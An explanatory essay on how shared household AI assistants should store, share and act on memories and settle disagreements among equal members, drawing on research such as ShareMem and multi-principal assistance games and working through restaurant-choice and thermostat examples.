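*GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists households among the settings where researchers have neglected shared assistants. Its benchmark requires an assistant to help people with legitimate requests, respect limits on access and forget information when asked. Each of these is easy to do alone, but harder to combine with the others. For example, an assistant that shared nothing from its memory would respect the limits but fail to give Nadia the peanut warning.

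### Sharing know-how while keeping tastes personal

Some of what an assistant learns from one person could help everybody. If Marek's complaint teaches it to check a restaurant's closing time before ordering, Nadia benefits too. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose ShareMem, a method that shares this kind of experience but not people's preferences.

Each user has an agent with two stores, one for preferences and one for experience. A language model turns what happened in a task into a general procedure, replacing personal details with instructions about what to look up. For example, "Leave out coriander" might become "check which ingredients the user dislikes". The method then merges useful procedures into a pool shared by all users. When an agent starts a new task, it can take procedures from the pool, but it looks up preferences only in its own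 user's store.

The researchers compared ShareMem with agents that had only their own user's memory, and with a version called Share-all that could also retrieve other users' preferences. One test covered deliveries, shopping and travel, and another covered writing code for users with particular requirements. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Services: own memory | Services: Share-all | Services: ShareMem | Coding: own memory | Coding: Share-all | Coding: ShareMem |
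|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 26.9 | 25.9 | 29.1 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 78.4 | 77.2 | 78.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18.3 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 56.2 | 50.1 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 | 68.1 | 63.0 | 69.0 |

ShareMem did best in every comparison, but the gains were small. In the services test, it beat the agents' own memory by about 1.8 points on average. Letting an agent use its own user's preferences raised the average far more, from about 7 to 22. In a third test, based on websites and recorded human demonstrations, the share of steps completed correctly was 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points higher with ShareMem than for agents with only their own user's experience.

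Adding other people's preferences sometimes lowered scores. Compared with using only the user's own memory, Gemma's coding score fell by about six points and Gemini's by about five. This happened even though Share-all labelled the preferences with their source, described them to the model as only hints, and reserved space for the user's own. The hints may have misled the models or just distracted them. Correct labels did not prevent the interference, so it is safer to filter out Marek's dislike of coriander than to show it to the model with his name attached.

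Hu and colleagues designed ShareMem for organisations and online platforms in which each user has an agent, and their results don't come from people sharing a home. The method would handle coriander well but could fail on peanuts. The agent might learn from Marek's remark to check for allergies before ordering food. But when Nadia placed an order, it would check her preferences, find no allergy and order the satay.

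### A fact about someone who didn't state it

The peanut remark is difficult to file because Marek said it, it concerns Ida, and Nadia needs it. A label that holds only one name can't record all of this. The two remarks need different entries even though the same person made them in the same conversation.

| | "No peanuts, my daughter is allergic" | "I dislike coriander" |
|---|---|---|
| Who said it | Marek | Marek |
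| Whom it concerns | Ida | Marek |
| Which meals it should affect | Everyone's, in case Ida eats some | Those Marek will eat |
| Who needs to know | Anyone who orders or prepares food there | Anyone choosing food for Marek |

The assistant also has to preserve these differences when it summarises its notes, because "Marek dislikes coriander" can easily turn into "the family avoids coriander". *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, proposes that writing something to a shared memory should never silently widen the range of people and situations it applies to. That rule would prevent the coriander mistake. It would still let the assistant apply the peanut allergy more widely if it did so openly. For example, it could ask Marek, "Should I leave peanuts out of everyone's orders?"

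Summaries can also make an uncertain statement sound definite. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which stored notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. If Marek says that Ida "might be allergic to kiwi" and the note reads "Ida is allergic to kiwi", Nadia may avoid kiwi for years because of a single afternoon of itching. If the note also named Marek as the source, she could at least ask him about it.

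Filing the peanut warning under Marek alone would also risk losing it if he moved out and the family deleted his profile. The coriander note could be deleted with the profile, but the warning would have to stay for as long as Ida was allergic.

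## Rules for an assistant with several equal principals

Everyone in Ida's family wants her to stay well, so nobody would object to keeping the peanut warning. Rules are harder to justify when equal principals want different things. The table compares two products (Alexa+ and Gemini for Home), two prototypes (MAP and AgoraNest) and one benchmark (Muses-Bench). The product entries come from Amazon's and Google's documentation, not from observations in homes. People tried the prototypes for about an hour, and the benchmark is a simulation. "Unknown" marks points that the help pages and papers don't specify.

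| | Alexa+ | Gemini for Home | MAP | AgoraNest | Muses-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may store information | Apparently anyone speaking to a device on the account | Adult administrators, in Ask Home | Each person, in writing | Each registered user | Lasting memory not tested |
| Who may read it | Notes: anyone using a device on the account | Administrators; unknown whether they see each other's facts | Anyone who asks the Planner which rules it used | Parents get reports on children; unknown between adults | People on an access list |
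| Who may correct it | Notes: probably anyone who can hear them | Unknown for single facts | Users can correct a plan; unknown for stored preferences | Unknown | Not tested |
| Who may delete it | App users can archive notes; permanent deletion unknown | Administrators, all at once; unknown whether this erases other people's facts | Unknown | Unknown | Not tested |
| Who may trigger an action | Apparently anyone, unless someone limits purchases | Automations: administrators, and members with the Settings permission | Anyone who asks for a plan | Depends on the autonomy slider; unknown whose setting applies | The person with most authority, if instructions conflict |
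| What happens when members disagree | Unknown | Unknown | The Planner proposes a resolution; the scenarios' rules are discussion for housemates and alphabetical order for care residents | The app proposes a compromise; unknown if someone refuses | Authority decides; no rule for equals |

All five designs give more detail about who may use the system than about what happens when two permitted users want different things. They are also vaguer about correcting and deleting information than about storing it. A product without a rule for disagreements will still act in some way, perhaps by following the latest instruction or the person who has the app.

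The products differ mainly in that Amazon pools notes on one person's account, while Google lets two partners be administrators with the same powers. MAP and AgoraNest can propose compromises. Muses-Bench avoids the problem of equal principals by giving everyone a rank.

Household studies suggest five rules that could fill some of the gaps. They are inferences from how people behaved with older devices and still need testing with the new assistants.

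### Personal facts stay personal unless shared

One rule would let the assistant use a fact about one person only when serving that person, unless that person agreed to share it. When a woman asks the kitchen speaker to remember her antidepressant, the assistant could ask whether the note is just for her. If one partner says "we eat vegetarian at home," the assistant could store it as something that partner said and check with the other before applying it to both.

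Like separate memory stores, this rule could hide the peanut warning from someone who needs it, such as a babysitter. The assistant can reduce this risk by suggesting that people share safety facts when they save them. It can also share the consequence without the reason, telling the babysitter that Ida can't eat peanuts but not what her doctor wrote. Marek could still refuse to share. He is entitled to withhold his own diagnosis, but not Ida's allergy, because Nadia is equally responsible for Ida.

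### Rules that vary by action

He et al. give the example of a babysitter who unlocks the front door from inside the house. This is much less risky than the babysitter leaving a rule that unlocks the door whenever anyone rings. Both actions involve the same person and lock, so a single permission for the lock would allow both or neither.

People don't set finer permissions, and the Seattle households mostly gave up on a far simpler system. Sensible defaults would spare households from having to set the rules, and He and colleagues looked for permissions that respondents agreed on so that companies could use them as defaults. Four classes of action might be enough: those that are free and easily undone, those that cost money, those that continue until someone stops them, and those that reveal or erase stored information. Any such defaults will suit some homes badly, but so does treating all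 actions alike.

### Asking the people affected

Before taking an action that is expensive or has lasting effects, the assistant should consult the people who will pay for it or be affected by it. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025) quotes an adult who complained that an assistant had scheduled their day without asking.

Software can force an assistant to ask users before it acts. *SHACR* (2026) describes a system in which a language model looks for conflicts between home automations and proposes repairs. The software, not just an instruction in the prompt, prevents the model from making a change until a user approves it. In *Routine Creation in Multi-User Contexts*, Barricelli and Fogli present an assistant that detects when a new routine may conflict with an existing one and guides the user to a solution.

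Neither method would necessarily help the partner who works until midnight and wakes to music at seven. A program that compares routines finds no conflict if she never made a routine for sleeping. And approval adds little if it comes only from the partner who wanted the music.

Asking everyone affected also lets any of them block a plan by not answering, as Nadia could with the weekend away. The assistant could limit this by holding a refundable booking, or by giving her a deadline and telling Marek when it passes. It should treat silence as a refusal only when the plan would place a substantial burden on the silent person. Nadia could still stop the trip by not answering, but she is one of the two people who would have to go.

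### Small choices go to the person present

Respondents to He and colleagues' survey generally wanted other people to be able to control the lights and thermostat when those people were at home. This supports letting whoever is in the room make choices that are easy to reverse. If Marek is alone in the kitchen, he can dim the lights. When Nadia comes in, her wishes count as much as his.

The person present may be missing information, though. Lee and colleagues imagine a household robot that one person has told to keep the kitchen counter clear because the caulk is fresh. Someone else, who doesn't know this, asks it to put the groceries there. Moving groceries is normally easy to undo, but damaged caulk takes longer to repair. The robot should mention the earlier instruction before it acts.

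Someone who works from home would also make far more of these choices than someone with a long commute, and a few degrees of extra heating every day add up to a large bill. The best solution is to have each choice expire when the person leaves and to treat the monthly cost as a shared expense that everyone must agree to.

### Unresolved disputes return to the household

Survey respondents in *You, Me, and IoT* who reported disagreements at home over connected devices most often dealt with the conflict by discussing appropriate use. Changing the settings came next, followed by agreeing not to use certain features. One participant talked a roommate out of putting a camera near the entrance because people might not be fully dressed.

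An assistant that hands every dispute back to the household would disappoint the MAP participants who were glad to hand over this work. Discussion also favours whoever argues better or, like Tom with the heating, is happy with the current setting. The assistant could give Tom less reason to delay by alternating between his temperature and Lena's until they agree. It can also take on the tedious part of the discussion, listing what each person asked for and suggesting options. Yang and colleagues, who built Muses-Bench, write that people should be able to contest an assistant's decision, which they can do only if they know it made one.

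Alternating works for a thermostat, but three hungry people need one restaurant tonight.

### Thai, steak or pizza

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share a flat and want to eat out together. Each rates three restaurants from 0 to 10, and for now the ratings are honest. The last three columns show the values the assistant would compare under different aggregation rules.

| Restaurant | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Equal sum | Lowest rating | Weighted sum |
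|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Thai | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 2 | **6.4** |
| Steakhouse | 1 | 10 | 8 | **19** | 1 | 4.2 |
| Pizza | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | **6** | 6.0 |

If the assistant adds the ratings with equal weight, it chooses the steakhouse. If it protects whoever would be worst off, it chooses pizza, since nobody rates pizza below 6. If it follows a precedence rule that puts Ana first, it chooses Thai. All three results come from the same honest ratings, so better information about their tastes would not settle the question.

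The weighted sum gives Ana a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, so Thai wins with a score of 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.4. Such weights can arise without anyone choosing them. If Ana set up the assistant and talks to it most, it may have dozens of notes about her tastes and two about Ben's. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model without an explicit rule may favour assertive wording or the people who talk to it most, though they don't test this for restaurants.

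A small bias toward Ana can change the result. If Ben and Cleo split the remaining weight equally, the steakhouse wins as long as Ana's weight is below 0.375, which is only slightly above an equal share of one third. Pizza wins from there up to about 0.54, and Thai wins above that.

The choice matters more if they go out every Friday. Over nine Fridays at the steakhouse, Ana's ratings add up to 9, Ben's to 90 and Cleo's to 72. They could take turns choosing instead, a kind of fairness that the children in AgoraNest's workshop asked for. Ana's total would rise only to 33, because Ben and Cleo would both pick the steakhouse on their turns. Pizza every week would give each of them 54, assuming nobody got tired of it.

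### What Ana gains by exaggerating

Now suppose Ana knows that the assistant gives everyone's ratings equal weight, and expects the steakhouse to win. She really rates the steakhouse at 1 and pizza at 6, but she claims 0 for the steakhouse, 10 for pizza and 9 for Thai. The totals become 18 for the steakhouse, 22 for pizza and 14 for Thai, so the assistant chooses pizza. By her real ratings, the lie gains her five points. A smaller lie, raising pizza from 6 to 8, would have been enough.

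Ben can respond by claiming to rate pizza at 0. This cuts pizza's sum to 16, and the steakhouse wins again with 18. The assistant now has two false ratings of pizza and can no longer identify it as acceptable to everyone.

Protecting the worst-off person doesn't remove the incentive to lie. If Ana rates Thai and the steakhouse honestly but claims 0 for pizza, the lowest ratings are 2 for Thai, 1 for the steakhouse and 0 for pizza. The assistant then chooses Thai instead of pizza, the compromise, and Ana gains three points.

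### Assistance games with several people

Researchers study this problem with assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes the basic version, in which a person and an assistant act to increase one shared reward. The assistant has to learn what the person wants. Because they share the reward, the person has no reason to mislead the assistant.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, July 2020) extended the model to an assistant that serves several people with different goals. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues developed it further in a December 2020 paper with the same main title. In both papers, each person first does something the assistant can observe, called a demonstration. The assistant then tries to choose what is best for the group, usually meaning the highest sum of rewards. Because each person cares only about their own reward, they may give a misleading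 demonstration.

The December paper applies a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard published in 1978. The theorem covers rules under which everybody has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, so nobody gains by guessing what the others will say. Roughly, when demonstrations have no consequences of their own, every such rule either allows only two outcomes, lets one person choose, or picks at random among rules of these two kinds.

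For dinner, the assistant could rule out one restaurant in advance and hold a vote on the other two. It could also let Ana decide, or draw a name and let that person decide. Gibbard's theorem allows such rules, but Fickinger and colleagues call them unacceptable. Drawing a name still seems tolerable among housemates, because it gives them equal chances and no reason to lie. However, it would never choose pizza, which is nobody's favourite, even though the housemates' ratings for pizza add up to 18. The total for a restaurant chosen by drawing a name would average 17.3.

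The researchers also showed that a computer can quickly find the false demonstration that most helps the person giving it when the assistant uses a common learning method. The method matches the average of what people demonstrate, so a person can shift the result by exaggerating. Suppose Tom sets the thermostat to 70, Priya to 72 and Lena to 74, and the assistant learns the average, 72. If Lena wants it to learn 74, she would need to set 3 × 74 − (70 + 72) = 80.

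### When lying costs something

Lena then has to sit in a room at 80 degrees. Fickinger and colleagues use this kind of cost to get around Gibbard's theorem. They call a method "collegial" if people get enough of their reward from their own demonstrations. Each person chooses the demonstration *d* that maximises

β*R*(*d*) + *E*[*R*(*a*)]

Here *R*(*d*) is the person's reward from the demonstration, and *E*[*R*(*a*)] is the reward they expect from the action *a* that the assistant chooses afterwards. The number β sets how much the demonstration matters compared with that action.

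Let *M* be the largest possible reward, and γ the smallest difference in reward between anyone's best option and a worse one. A person who gives a false demonstration loses at least βγ and can gain at most *M* by changing the assistant's choice. If β is greater than *M*/γ, no one can come out ahead by lying, whatever method the assistant uses to combine the demonstrations.

Suppose the assistant learns from what each housemate orders when eating alone. To keep up her pretence, Ana would have to order pizza instead of Thai, losing 9 − 6 = 3 points each time. If this moved the group's dinner from the steakhouse to pizza, she would gain 5 points, so she would come out ahead after faking one meal but not two. For all three housemates, *M* is 10 and the smallest gap is Cleo's 2 points between steak and pizza, so the guarantee requires a β above 5. If β is the number of meals people choose for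 themselves before each shared one, six would be enough.

Even a smaller penalty for voting dishonestly helps. The December paper considers three people who vote on three options, with each person's ratings scaled to add up to 1 and ties broken at random. When only the group's result matters, a voter has some reason to vote dishonestly in a third of all possible sets of ratings. This falls to a ninth when β is 1.

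Ana is among the people whose incentives change. Her scaled ratings are about 0.56 for Thai, 0.06 for the steakhouse and 0.38 for pizza. Suppose one of the other two votes for pizza and the other for the steakhouse. If Ana votes honestly for Thai, the result is a three-way tie worth 0.33 to her on average, while a vote for pizza gets her 0.38. But if she also has to eat the meal she votes for, she loses 0.19 by choosing pizza, which is more than she gains. The calculation for Ana supports the December figures, although the July paper gives a ninth as the reduction itself, which doesn't match them.

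Even when everyone is honest, an assistant can't learn enough from people's choices alone to serve them all well. If Ana orders Thai while Ben and Cleo order steak, the assistant never learns that all three like pizza well enough. Fickinger and colleagues proved in July that an assistant can serve one person perfectly by observing perfect choices, but that its losses can keep growing every round when it serves several people.

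Their remedy is to let people choose repeatedly and reward each option only the first time they pick it, so they have a reason to go through the options from best to worst. Each person's first choice then gets 1 point, their second 1/2 and their third 1/3, and the assistant picks an option at random in proportion to its points. Pizza would get 1.5 points, less than Thai with 1.67 or the steakhouse with 2.33, because a ranking doesn't record that Ana likes pizza nearly as much as Thai. Half the time, the published procedure also stops early and picks among the options with equal chances. The procedure limits how badly the assistant can do in the worst case, but few flatmates would want to use it for their Friday plans.

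These results assume that people have fixed preferences, know them and act only for themselves. In a home, Ben may want pizza because Ana would enjoy it. He may also be too embarrassed to lie to people he sees every morning. Fickinger and colleagues mention economic models in which guilt and altruism make lying costly, but leave both out of their own. They also say their methods apply to fairly simple problems. The mathematics shows that an assistant can't rely on ratings being honest, but it doesn't show how often housemates would lie about what they want for dinner.

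### What a 9 means, and who gets a rating

Adding ratings assumes that a point means the same for everyone. Suppose Ana feels twice as strongly as the others but uses the same scale. Doubling her numbers to 18, 2 and 12 changes the sums to 23 for Thai, 20 for the steakhouse and 24 for pizza, so pizza wins even though nobody's order of preference has changed. The July paper avoids the problem by assuming that everyone's ratings add up to 1, but such ratings can't show whether Ana cares more.

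Scaling doesn't stop her from exaggerating either. With honest ratings scaled this way, the steakhouse beats pizza 1.09 to 1.06. With her false ratings, pizza wins 1.21 to 1.03.

Scores also leave out people's reasons. Ana may give the steakhouse a 1 because the music is loud or because her religion forbids the food. If the reason is religion or an allergy, the assistant should exclude the restaurant before adding up the scores. As with MAP, people could present mild dislikes as absolute ones, but asking for a reason would at least make this more awkward.

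Leaving someone out can also change the result. If Cleo is at work and the assistant counts only Ana and Ben, pizza wins with 12, and Thai and the steakhouse get 11 each. That is fair if Cleo is eating elsewhere, but not if she is meeting them at eight. Leaving out whoever is away would also give Ana a reason to ask before Cleo got home. The assistant could use Cleo's stored ratings, as long as it checked that they were recent and told her it had used them. That is probably enough for a cheap dinner, but a stored preference shouldn't count as her consent to a holiday.

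Children need a different standing from adults. If Ana is eight and Ben and Cleo are her parents, they may decide where the family eats, but her enjoyment still matters as much as theirs. The formula could give her full weight in the sum but no power to give binding instructions. One child told Chandra and Navneet that when the family planned a film night, the assistant "only listened to my dad and ignored my ideas". A parent's authority over the final choice doesn't justify ignoring what the child wants.

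This standing also changes with age and subject. AgoraNest immediately alerts parents when a child searches for certain sensitive topics, including self-harm and drugs. These alerts are easier to defend for an eight-year-old than for a 16-year-old who wants to ask something in confidence, although a risk of self-harm may justify telling a parent at either age. Neither paper by Fickinger and colleagues addresses guardians, because everyone in their games is a principal with their own reward.

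### When one partner controls the other

All five rules assume that people can say no. Zeng and Roesner limited their Seattle study to households without abuse, because a determined abuser with physical access to the devices and more control over them poses a different design problem. They note that abusers have harassed people by controlling smart homes remotely and disguising this as automatic behaviour.

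If Ben frightens Ana, she may rate the steakhouse 10, and the assistant will detect complete agreement. Requiring people to give something up to demonstrate their preferences doesn't help, because if Ben also checks what Ana eats, her own meals will reflect his preferences. He can also make her share her notes or approve his bookings. If the assistant returns a dispute to the household, she has to settle it with him.

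The assistant probably can't tell fear from agreement by listening to a couple order dinner, so the protections that make most sense don't require it to. Adults should be able to keep a private memory that nobody else in the home can open, and leave a shared account without anyone's approval. A record of who created each automation would make it harder to pass off harassment as a malfunction. But the same record could show an abuser that their partner had asked the assistant for a shelter's number, so requests like that should never appear in the household's shared history.
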